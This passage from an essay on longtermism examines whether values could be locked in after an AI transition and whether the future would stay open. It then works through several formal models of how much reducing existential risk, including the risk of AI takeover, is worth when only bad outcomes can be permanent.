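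Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons why a gradual process would be easier to start than an immediate lock-in. The people in charge would not have to commit all the resources in advance, wait for all the necessary technology, or decide at the start what they wanted to lock in. They could first make society stable, then spend hundreds of years thinking about their values and slowly becoming more certain of them. There might then be no particular moment when the future closed, and so no obvious last chance to object.

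MacAskill thinks escape velocity may already be possible. He gives the example of the US Founding Fathers, whose liberal values have lasted for about 250 years in a modified but recognisable form. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and AI then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced the far future without having AI themselves. The example also offers some hope for openness, since these values have lasted while people continued to revise them.

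### Why the future might stay open

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, and they have usually failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and fined people who stayed away from Anglican services. MacAskill cites both queens as evidence that people in power will try to entrench their views, but Elizabeth's reversal of Mary's policies is also evidence that successors will try to undo what earlier rulers entrenched.

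Even very large shocks can have few lasting effects. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, describes research on the effects of American bombing in Japan and Vietnam. Half a century later, the areas hit hardest did not differ significantly from those hit least in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found some effects that may have lasted much longer, such as the plough's influence on the division of labour between men and women, but Thorstad notes that many of these findings are controversial.

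This evidence comes from a world in which every leader died and no government could rely on perfectly loyal soldiers. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles eventually. AI could remove many of the historical sources of change, so the historical record is weaker evidence about the period after the transition than it appears. But it is the only record we have, and nobody has shown that all the sources of change would disappear together.

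Competition between societies may be the hardest of them to remove. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Karnofsky accepts that governments with advanced AI could still attack one another, but he gives reasons why this might eventually stop. A lead of a few months in AI could become a lead of several centuries in technology, which might leave one power in control of the Earth. The major powers might also agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might be too hard to attack.

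The economist Robin Hanson, who led the work on grabby aliens, doubts that one power is likely to win. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Cities and nations outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can last forever, but in practice it "consistently rots". Immortal beings could also keep competing with one another, as bacteria do. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument therefore requires a single power that somehow keeps its values stable and also takes over the world. Only one of MacAskill's scenarios seems to Hanson remotely capable of producing such a power, and he is sceptical of it. In that scenario, called "foom", a single AI very quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else.

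*AGI and Lock-in*, published a year after Hanson's review, partly answers the objection about values. Ordinary software rots partly because people keep changing it and the systems around it, whereas the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would put much of its effort into comparing its AI systems with the originals. The objection about takeover is harder to answer, because the paper assumes that the institution is already dominant and does not argue that one will be. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that rival countries could instead bind themselves with a treaty that both sides' AI systems enforce. No single power would have to win, but each side would need a reliable way to check what the other's AI systems would do.

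Competition would not necessarily keep the future open either. Over a long time, it might favour whichever beings worked hardest and seized the most resources, until such beings filled the galaxy. Karnofsky distinguishes this outcome from "true dynamism", in which important events remain unpredictable. An observer could have roughly predicted the outcome of competition, even though nobody chose to lock it in. Step 2 therefore requires a world whose future has not been settled by a dominant power or by unrestrained competition, and its inhabitants might have to protect that openness deliberately.

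Some rulers might want to keep the future open. Even a dictator could choose to reflect or give up power, and people who were very unsure about their values might prefer to leave the biggest decisions to later generations. They would probably still want to protect the conditions for a good debate. Hanson warns that a central authority strong enough to protect those conditions could itself become permanent, which would defeat the purpose.

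Societies that start with very different values might also come to want much the same things, if there are moral truths that careful thinkers eventually discover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that in this case only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could hold on to just any values. This makes it less likely that the winners of the transition would impose arbitrary values forever, but it gives step 2 little support. If every reasonable path led to the same outcome, the decisions made after a success would matter less than the argument supposes.

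### Does extinction last while values wash out?

At Tremlett's symposium on 17 March 2025, Mogensen contrasted extinction with wash-out, then asked whether MacAskill's case for improving the future depended on being fairly confident that a lock-in event would happen soon. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was more likely than extinction, and named AI-enforced institutions and defence-dominant star systems as the two ways it could happen. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said a lot might depend on what counted as lock-in and he had not thought about it much.

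MacAskill's comparison is weaker evidence against step 2 than it may seem. He was thinking especially of a point of no return for total extinction, which he put at about 1 to 5 per cent this century in the same discussion. Lock-in could be several times as likely as that and still be unlikely. His other estimates suggest that he thinks lock-in is considerably more likely than this, but his claim to Mogensen is consistent with a future that most likely stays open.

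He also described how a temporary change can have permanent effects, which he called a "billiards dynamic". For example, what people do today about the rights of digital minds might matter mostly because it would influence a later event that locked those rights in. If he is right, an early improvement only has to last until the lock-in event and push it in the right direction, rather than last for millions of years by itself.

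It may be hard to know which direction is right. Mogensen worried about effects that fade, but Thorstad uses "washing out" for a different problem, in which effects may last but we cannot tell whether they will be good or bad. The Roman sacking of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, and it is still very hard to say whether that was for the better. When an action's possible benefits and harms are about equally likely, they largely cancel out in its expected value.

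Thorstad illustrates this with a simple model from the economists Gabaix and Laibson. Suppose that before making a forecast, we think an action's long-run value is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a normal distribution around zero and variance *p*. We then forecast that its value will be *s*, and our forecast contains a random error with variance *n*. The best estimate of the action's value is not *s* but *Ds*, where

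*D* = 1 / (1 + *n*/*p*).

If the error is as variable as the value, *D* is one half, and we should count only half of the forecast benefit. If *n* is 99 times *p*, *D* is 0.01, so a forecast benefit of 100 units should count as 1.

Lock-in keeps the result of a decision from fading, but it does not reduce *n*. A billiards dynamic might increase *n*, since we would have to predict both the later event and our effect on it. Much of the future could therefore be settled soon after the transition, even if people today have little idea how to settle it well. This is a gap in the case against Mogensen, but it does not show that the future would stay open, because it concerns our ability to improve the outcome, while step 2 concerns whether there would be an outcome left to decide.

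### Which decisions would come later?

A successful transition would probably leave several major decisions open, but people might have to make them within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI is more likely than not to produce at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, starting soon after it matches human researchers. In the simplest model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and equipment shortages, and conservatively project a ten-million-fold increase. If they are even roughly right, people alive today would face choices that seem to belong to their distant descendants, and would make them with the institutions that the transition had left them.

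The legal status of digital minds would be one of the earliest questions, and might arise before the transition was over. Governments would have to decide whether these minds could own property, refuse to be tortured or vote. A rule of one vote for each copy would give most political power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. An early mistake might also be hard to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that companies have a motive to train AI systems to prefer servitude or to deny that they are conscious. If companies did this, a later generation could not find out whether it was mistreating these systems just by asking them.

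A world government could also form within years, either because one country outgrew all the others combined or because the major powers agreed to share control of technologies that none of them could manage alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the design of its constitution would be enormously important, because a government with no foreign rivals and AI to enforce its rules might last for an extremely long time. Forming such a government would be a turning point after the transition, but it could also prevent most later ones.

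The next contest might be over the solar system's resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a country or company that captured much of the rest could dominate everyone else without fighting them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land, even though its form of government has changed completely more than once. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one commenter guessed that someone could begin building a Dyson swarm, a vast group of solar collectors around the Sun, within 10 to 35 years.

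People might have to allocate the stars soon after that. About 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and the Sun produces enough energy in less than a minute to send a one-kilogram probe to each of them at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Probes could reach the closest ten star systems in about a decade, but they would need 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a proposal to put a superintelligent AI on each probe to stop the new colony from seizing resources that belong to others. If governments adopted it, they would be setting property law for places that nobody would visit for billions of years.

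*How to make the future better* suggests that we might want to delay widespread space settlement and resource extraction to keep our options open. If governments agreed to wait a thousand years and could enforce the agreement, the pivotal decision about how to allocate space would fall to people very unlike us. But a single country or company that broke the agreement might gain an unbeatable lead, so enforcing the delay would require strong institutions.

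Contact with aliens would almost certainly come much later. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite models in which the wait is probably billions of years, even on assumptions that make aliens fairly common. They consider aliens the most likely cause of an end to an otherwise permanent lock-in, because an alien civilisation might be stronger than ours when the two first met. If territory in space is easy to defend, though, each side could keep its territory and go on as before. Such meetings may also have a time limit. In about 150 billion years, space will have expanded so much that no one can travel beyond the nearest few dozen galaxies, and an institution that controlled all of them by then would never face an outside rival again.

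## If only the bad outcome is permanent, how much is it worth to avoid it?

The value of avoiding even a permanent catastrophe depends on what people would have instead and how long they would keep it. If a successful AI transition leaves the world exposed to another catastrophe, preventing the present one may only postpone the loss. So if only bad outcomes can be permanent, preventing one is less valuable than it would be if good outcomes could last too.

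### A model with three states

A simple model gives an idea of how much less. Suppose humanity has survived the transition and its future is open. In each later century, humanity has a chance *b* of falling into permanent catastrophe and a chance *g* of reaching lasting security, after which no catastrophe can happen. Otherwise the future stays open, and the chances are the same in the next century.

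Let *P* be the probability that an open future eventually becomes secure. It may do so this century, with probability *g*. Or it may stay open, with probability 1 − *b* − *g*, and then it has the same chance *P* from that point on. So

*P* = *g* + (1 − *b* − *g*)*P*, which gives *P* = *g* / (*b* + *g*).

Only the ratio between the two chances affects the final odds. If both doubled, the open period would end sooner, but security would be just as likely. The open period lasts 1 / (*b* + *g*) centuries on average.

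Now suppose the transition carries its own risk of catastrophe, say 10 per cent, and someone reduces it to 9 per cent. This adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching the open state. The table shows the value of that extra point in three cases. It assumes that a secure future would last a million centuries, that every century of a human-led future is equally valuable, and that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value.

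| Later risk per century (*b*) | Chance of security per century (*g*) | Eventual chance of security | Average length of the open period | Security gained from a one-point cut today | Expected centuries gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 100 centuries | None | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 50 centuries | 0.5 points | About 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | About 91% | About 91 centuries | About 0.9 points | About 9,100 |

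If only bad outcomes are permanent, *g* is zero. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, and cutting today's risk by one percentage point delays it by one century on average. When *g* is 1 per cent, the same cut is worth about 5,000 times as much, even though each open century is just as dangerous. Also reducing the later risk to a tenth of its level less than doubles that value. The secure future's length of a million centuries is arbitrary, but a longer one would only widen the gap between the case without security and the other two.

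One expected century is still a lot by ordinary standards. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its risk by one percentage point also saves, in expectation, about 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. Those benefits alone could easily justify prevention. But the strict asymmetry removes the much larger value that longtermists usually claim for prevention, which comes from the millions of centuries that might follow.

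The same reasoning applies to futures worse than extinction, which are worse than a good future by *v* + *d* per century. If a world that avoids such a future now will fall into it 100 centuries later anyway, avoiding it now gains 100(*v* + *d*). That may be an enormous amount, but the suffering still starts eventually and then lasts forever.

If only the bad outcome is permanent, an AI takeover could produce more value in total than human success, even if the AI civilisation were much less valuable per century. Suppose it is a thousandth as valuable per century as a human-led civilisation but lasts for a million centuries. In total it would be worth 1,000 human-led centuries, ten times as much as a human-led future that ends in extinction after 100. So anyone who thinks that human success would always remain exposed to extinction, but that an AI takeover would still be worse, has to say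 that an AI civilisation would be worth almost nothing per century.

### High risk later makes prevention worth less now

The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar result in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model, taken from Ord, contains only exposed futures. Each century of human existence has value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals the value of four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent, and of 999 centuries at 0.1 per cent.

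Suppose an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. Thorstad proves that it is worth *fv*, whatever the value of *r*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth the same whether the risk per century is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A higher risk allows a bigger cut, but it also shortens the expected future by the same factor. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one more century.

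The result is worse for pessimists if the action removes a fixed number of percentage points, because its value is then *fv*/*r*. A one-point cut is worth one century when the risk is 1 per cent, as in the three-state model without security, but only a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent. Thorstad calls this a "dialectical flip". People who want to show that prevention matters tend to argue that existential risk is high, but high risk weakens their case unless they expect it to fall later.

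Later centuries may be more valuable than this one, because more people will live in them or people will live better. Thorstad finds that such growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but not by much if the risk stays high. If the *N*th century from now is worth *N*² times as much as the present one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries at a constant risk of 20 per cent, and almost 50,000 at 0.2 per cent. When the risk is high, being able to reduce it in every future century with one action does not make the reduction much more valuable either. Without growth, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in all centuries is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45.

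These results affect some well-known estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, which makes about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this assumes humanity will last the whole billion years if it avoids extinction now. If each century carried a 1 per cent risk, the expected number of future lives would be about 10<sup>11</sup>, and the same reduction would save about 1,000. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, a constant risk would have to be below about two in a million per century.

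The later risk may also come from a different source than the present one. Thorstad shows this with Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of reducing biological risks by 1 per cent. One of their models gives $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad adds other dangers that bring the total risk to 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, whereas good global health programmes save a year of life for roughly $100. Likewise, a successful AI transition is worth less if engineered pandemics or wars will probably destroy the civilisation that comes out of it.

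This puts numbers on Ben Millwood's point about merely delaying extinction. Millwood was replying to the view that extinction is permanent and little else is, and added that whatever makes survival last might make other things last too. If spreading through space would protect humanity from any single disaster, it might also protect our ideas and social structures. Millwood still thought it reasonable to believe that only survival would become permanent, but that belief needs a further argument that whatever secures the species would not also secure its institutions.

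### The time of perils

Most people who think that existential risk is high and that reducing it is enormously important reply that the risk will fall to a permanently low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. This is the time of perils hypothesis, and in the three-state model it is the claim that *g* is well above zero.

Thorstad accepts that the hypothesis could restore the value of prevention, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He calculates that cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent per century. The same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries if the danger lasts 20 centuries, because humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long. It is worth 1.6 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries but the risk then falls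 only to 1 per cent per century.

He compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long and happy life if they survive it. That person should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the danger lasted a year instead, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

The three-state model gives pessimists a similar reason for caution. Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. If an open future stayed that dangerous in every later century, humanity would have an even chance of ever becoming secure only if *g* were also one in six. If *g* were 1 per cent, the chance would be about 6 per cent.

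Security need not arrive all at once, though. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about a 98 per cent chance of never suffering one, even though the risk never reached zero. So the time of perils hypothesis requires the risk to fall fast enough, for long enough, that all the later risks add up to little.

Sagan and Ord hope that the risk will fall because humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person, and says it may become more prudent, patient and united as it matures. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk by as much as pessimists need. Unity, for example, might lead a country with 5 per cent of the world's population to care about everyone's survival instead of only its own citizens'. But this would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important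 to that country, and pessimists need the risk to fall by a larger factor.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed argument using a model of economic growth. As people become richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so it makes sense for them to spend more of their income on safety. Existential risk might rise at first and then fall towards zero, as some economists believe pollution does in countries that grow rich.

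Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has three doubts. First, the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists worry mainly about new technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Second, safety technologies can also be dangerous. A system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it, so Ord thinks researching one would be a bad idea. Third, the model's result holds if society divides its resources in the best possible way, but each country has a reason to let others pay for global safety.

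Thorstad also doubts that settling space would make people safe soon enough. But he deliberately leaves out the argument that matters most after an AI transition, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. This is the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that can manage the risks. His case against the time of perils is therefore weakest for the successes that the asymmetry argument is about. A world with aligned superintelligence might become secure much sooner than one that relied on growing wisdom or wealth, or it might create new dangers just as quickly.

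### Both outcomes have to last

A difference between two outcomes lasts only as long as both of them would have lasted. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* builds this condition into a model of attempts to put the world into a better state when it would otherwise have been in a worse one. The gain is short-lived if the better state is unstable, and also if the worse state is unstable, because the world would then soon have recovered without anyone's help.

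Tarsney calls events that erase the difference "exogenous nullifying events". When the aim is to prevent extinction, a later catastrophe can erase the difference by destroying the civilisation that was saved. If extinction does happen, a new intelligent species or an alien civilisation can erase the difference by taking the lost civilisation's place. If these events together happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that the difference still exists after *t* years is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

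The permanence of the bad outcome can add little on its own to the value of avoiding it. Suppose a civilisation that survives today can expect to last another 10,000 years. If extinction is permanent, saving that civilisation makes a difference for 10,000 years on average. If a replacement would appear after 100 million years on average, saving it makes a difference for 9,999 years. Permanence therefore adds only one year to the effect of preventing extinction. But if the civilisation could last for billions of years, the chance of a replacement would matter a great deal.

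Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million, on public health programmes in poor countries or on reducing existential risk, to see how stable survival has to be. The health programmes would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year of healthy life. For existential risk, he assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for the next thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he estimates that it would raise the chance by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

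If people stay on Earth and civilisation produces 6 billion life years annually, as Tarsney assumes, this change is worth 0.00012 life years per year. It would take about 83 million years to match the public health programmes. Reducing existential risk therefore does more good only if *r* is below 0.000000012 per year. Tarsney doubts that a civilisation confined to one planet could be that stable.

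The threshold is much easier to meet if people settle other stars. In Tarsney's model of this case, they expand in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light from the year 3022, with 300 million people around an average star. Reducing existential risk is then the better option if *r* is below 0.000135 per year, or about one nullifying event every 7,400 years. A civilisation that lasts ten times as long can fill a region ten times as wide, with a thousand times the volume, and enjoy it for ten times as long. Over part of the range, dividing *r* by ten therefore makes the spending 10,000 times as valuable.

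A constant catastrophe risk of 1 per cent per century is about 0.0001 per year, which is just inside this threshold. So even if humanity never achieves security, reducing existential risk would do about three times as much good as the public health programmes, provided that humanity expands through space and replacements are rare. If people stayed on Earth, it would do less than an eight-thousandth as much. Prevention can therefore still be a good use of money under the strict asymmetry, but that depends on how fast humanity expands before it ends.

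Thorstad thinks civilisation would spread more slowly than Tarsney assumes, because settlers would take about 1,000 years to fill a new planet before they had much reason to move on. If the next star is five light years away, civilisation spreads at about half a per cent of the speed of light, and Tarsney's threshold falls to 0.0000145 per year. A risk of 1 per cent per century, or about 0.0001 per year, is well above that. The objection is weaker for a civilisation of AI systems, which could copy themselves much faster than people have children. Thorstad also says that digital populations might be far more likely to expand.

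Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, who examined an earlier draft of Tarsney's paper in 2022, objected that his model includes nullifying events only after the first 1,000 years. They argued that someone who doubts we can influence the distant future will not grant that an effect lasts that long. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, the omission matters little, because about 90 per cent of the effect would survive the ten centuries. At 20 per cent per century, only about 11 per cent of it would survive. Tarsney could reply that his estimate of what $1 million achieves already refers to survival until 3022. But that estimate is a guess, and a more generous one changes the answer. If the money raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion and a future Earth produced 100 times as much value as today's, even an Earthbound civilisation would need only *r* below 0.006 per year, a risk of about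 45 per cent per century.

### When success is open but secure

Survival regains its long-run value if a successful transition also makes people safe from later permanent catastrophes, even though some of their choices could still go badly. Preventing a takeover today would then secure the whole range of human-led futures. Its value would be the average value of those futures, so nobody would need to know in advance which one people would choose.

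Suppose a secure future is equally likely to be mediocre, with a value of 20, or excellent, with a value of 100. Reaching it is worth 60 on average, so cutting the risk of missing it by one percentage point is worth 0.6. If the same future stayed at risk and had no chance of becoming secure, most of this value would disappear, however good people's choices were.

This reading makes survival as permanent as extinction, so it gives up part of the original claim. The remaining asymmetry is that the bad outcome would settle everything, while the good one would settle only that people survive and keep control. Mogensen needs this reading, because his contrast supports a focus on extinction only if the effects of survival last. Parfit also assumed something like it. Bostrom's calculation about a billion years on Earth requires an even stronger assumption, because it leaves out every later risk.

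Greaves and MacAskill also need survival to be stable, because they treat humanity's existence as a persistent state. Thorstad's low estimates hold only if humanity's survival stays at risk for a long time. Tarsney doesn't have to assume either, because his *r* can represent a secure civilisation or a fragile one. The four-step argument supports putting prevention before nearly everything else only if success is secure, but that security weakens the asymmetry.

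### Uncertainty about *b* and *g*

Nobody knows whether a successful transition would bring security, so people have to average over the possibilities. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance that *g* is zero and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 per cent, with *b* at 1 per cent either way. A one-point cut in today's risk is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5,000, or about 500 centuries. Nearly all of this value comes from the possibility that the person thinks unlikely.

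*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply posted on a forum for effective altruists, makes a similar argument. It supposes a 10 per cent chance that civilisation could ever reduce existential risk to nearly zero and, if it could, a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would destroy it first. Together, these make prevention 100 times less valuable than if security were guaranteed. But if the future could contain 10<sup>52</sup> happy lives, as one estimate has it, dividing by 100 hardly matters. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years.

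This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a single constant risk and concludes that prevention has little value, but it requires an extra assumption. A commenter on the first of these posts pointed out that the old argument required only a dangerous technology and a large future. The new one also requires that the technology, used well, would remove nearly all the other risks, and people who don't believe in superintelligence may see no reason to accept that.

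Uncertainty about *b* raises the eventual chance of security, while uncertainty about *g* lowers it. If both are known to be 1 per cent, the chance is 50 per cent. If *b* is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, which has the same average, the chance rises to about 63 per cent, because the lower value raises it more than the higher value reduces it. If *g* is instead equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, the chance falls to 33 per cent, because security is impossible when *g* is zero and the higher value doesn't make up for that. Putting average values into the formula therefore understates the chance of security when only *b* is uncertain and overstates it when only *g* is.

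Even if civilisation never becomes secure, uncertainty about the risk can make a long future more likely than it would be at the average risk. Tarsney notes that an unknown constant rate behaves like a falling one, because the longer a civilisation survives, the more likely it is that its risk was low all along. Suppose that *b* is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent per century. After 100 centuries without a catastrophe, the probability that the lower figure is correct is 73 per cent, and after 500 it is more than 99 per cent. The expected length of the future is 5,050 centuries, compared with about 200 if the risk were the average of the two.

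Tarsney assumes a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that *r* is at most one in a million per year. Even these small chances make his $1 million about 47 times as valuable as the public health programmes. If he also allows a one in a million chance that each star could support 10<sup>25</sup> happy lives at a time, it becomes more than 100 billion times as valuable. Friedman and colleagues think an unjustified assumption about the expected value of settling space biases these results upwards. Tarsney's calculation does assume that the other ways of settling space are, on average, no worse than nothing.

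Tarsney is uneasy about resting so much on such small probabilities. Many people doubt that anyone should give up a fairly certain benefit for a one in a trillion chance of an astronomical one, even if the expected value is higher. But the asymmetry argument doesn't need such small chances. Suppose a secure future would last a million centuries, and *b* and *g* are both 1 per cent if security is possible. Then a one in 5,000 chance that it is possible doubles the value of prevention. If the chance is one in ten, the possibility of security accounts for more than 99 per cent of that value, so for someone with these beliefs, almost the whole reason to prevent catastrophe would be that a good outcome might be permanent too.

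## Does the present matter mostly because of what could be lost?

If a good outcome might be permanent, people have more reason to prevent a catastrophe, but they also have a reason to care which good outcome they get. Step 3 of the argument leaves out this second reason. It assumes that people today can do lasting good only by avoiding disaster, because later generations will undo whatever else they achieve. Testing that assumption requires a way to compare avoiding a disaster with improving the futures without one.

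### Two ways to add value

MacAskill and Guive Assadi offer a simple method in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare an action *x* with a baseline action *b*, which means wasting the time or money that *x* would have used. *P*<sub>*x*</sub> is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action *x*, and *K*<sub>*x*</sub> is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe happens. *P*<sub>*b*</sub> and *K*<sub>*b*</sub> are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action increases expected value by

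(*P*<sub>*x*</sub> − *P*<sub>*b*</sub>)*K*<sub>*b*</sub> + *P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*K*<sub>*x*</sub> − *K*<sub>*b*</sub>).

The term (*P*<sub>*x*</sub> − *P*<sub>*b*</sub>)*K*<sub>*b*</sub> is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The term *P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*K*<sub>*x*</sub> − *K*<sub>*b*</sub>) is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Making an AI takeover less bad counts in neither term, because the formula gives every catastrophe the same value.

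The two kinds of impact can conflict. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. Its existential impact is (1 − 0.99)*K*<sub>*b*</sub> = 0.01*K*<sub>*b*</sub>, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95*K*<sub>*b*</sub> − *K*<sub>*b*</sub>) = −0.05*K*<sub>*b*</sub>. Overall, the government would reduce value by about 4 per cent of *K*<sub>*b*</sub>.

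This result depends on how long each effect lasts. If the authoritarian control faded after a few thousand years, the loss would be very small compared with the value of a future of millions of centuries, and the government would be worth having. It would also be worth having if the danger kept coming back. A 1 per cent risk in each of six centuries adds up to nearly 6 per cent, more than the 5 per cent that people would lose by preventing it. So the example relies on the assumption, contrary to step 2, that a world can avoid catastrophe and still make itself permanently worse.

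The formula can also be used to compare preventing catastrophe with improving successful futures. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 per cent. Raising it by one percentage point adds 0.01*K*<sub>*b*</sub>. Adding as much without changing the risk would require making successful futures 1.25 per cent better on average, since 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.01. If the chance of success were only 20 per cent, the required improvement would be 5 per cent. Pessimists about the transition therefore have more reason to concentrate on prevention, because any improvement they make to successful futures will probably never be realised.

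These figures assume that the improvement lasts. If later generations undid nine-tenths of it, the 1.25 per cent would become 12.5 per cent. If they undid all of it, no improvement could match even a tiny reduction in risk, and step 3 would be true. Step 3 therefore depends both on how hard it is to make an improvement and on how much of it would last.

### If every success were about equally good

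The advice in step 3 matches Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Following the rule in the bioweapons case means choosing the world government. In a passage that appears in Tremlett's *Announcing* (2025), Bostrom calls Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims besides preventing disaster.

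MacAskill and Assadi argue against a more precise version, which is that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might need to have at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible impact on existential risk. A commenter in the online discussion of their paper objected that it was unclear whether Bostrom had believed anything so strong. A rule of thumb can be useful without being true, and critics would have to offer a better rule to replace it, not just show that better actions exist. Another commenter thought that the United States, China and Russia could agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values to lock in.

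These are good reasons to keep Maxipok as a practical guide, but they aren't enough to support step 3, which says that most of what is at stake today lies in avoiding catastrophe. One way to support it is to assume what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy: whatever people do, the future will almost certainly be worth either very little or some particular large amount. If every success is about equally good, nobody can gain much by choosing between them.

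The successes would have to be very close in value for this to work. Suppose they were all worth between 99 and 100, and a catastrophe were worth zero. A donor who cut the risk of catastrophe by one in a million would add about 0.0001 to the expected value of the future. Another donor could do as much good by raising the value of the average success by 0.0001, a tiny change even within that narrow range. MacAskill and Assadi therefore also assume that people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, and that differences between successes are very small compared with the gap between success and catastrophe. They consider these assumptions fairly innocuous, which may be true for a decision by a world government but is less obvious for a single donor.

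One reason to expect successes to be so similar is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might then go on to achieve 90 per cent.

They also consider an economic argument for this view. Suppose a person's utility is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral goods. If *f* flattens as *x* grows while *g* rises linearly, a rich enough person will spend nearly everything on moral goods. With *f*(*x*) = 1,000 ln *x* and *g*(*y*) = *y*, for example, anyone with more than 1,000 units spends exactly 1,000 on themselves. Someone with 2,000 units spends half on moral goods, and someone with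 a million spends 99.9 per cent. The owners of galaxies might therefore do a lot of good even if they cared about it only slightly.

But some people have selfish desires that never run out, such as living as long as possible or collecting star systems. Many people might also compete without limit to be the richest. And people who spend their wealth on moral goods might be wrong about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of building endless temples to a favourite god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid ever hearing the arguments.

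Successes could also be similar in value if there is a limit to how good any future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion wonderfully happy people, at peace and free from unnecessary suffering, on an Earth that has recovered from environmental damage. Their intuition is that no future, however good, would justify giving up this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of that future. One way to represent such a limit is to apply a function that levels off, such as tanh, to the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If the utopia's total wellbeing is 3 on some scale, its value is tanh(3), or about 0.995, and a civilisation a billion times as large could never be worth more than 1.

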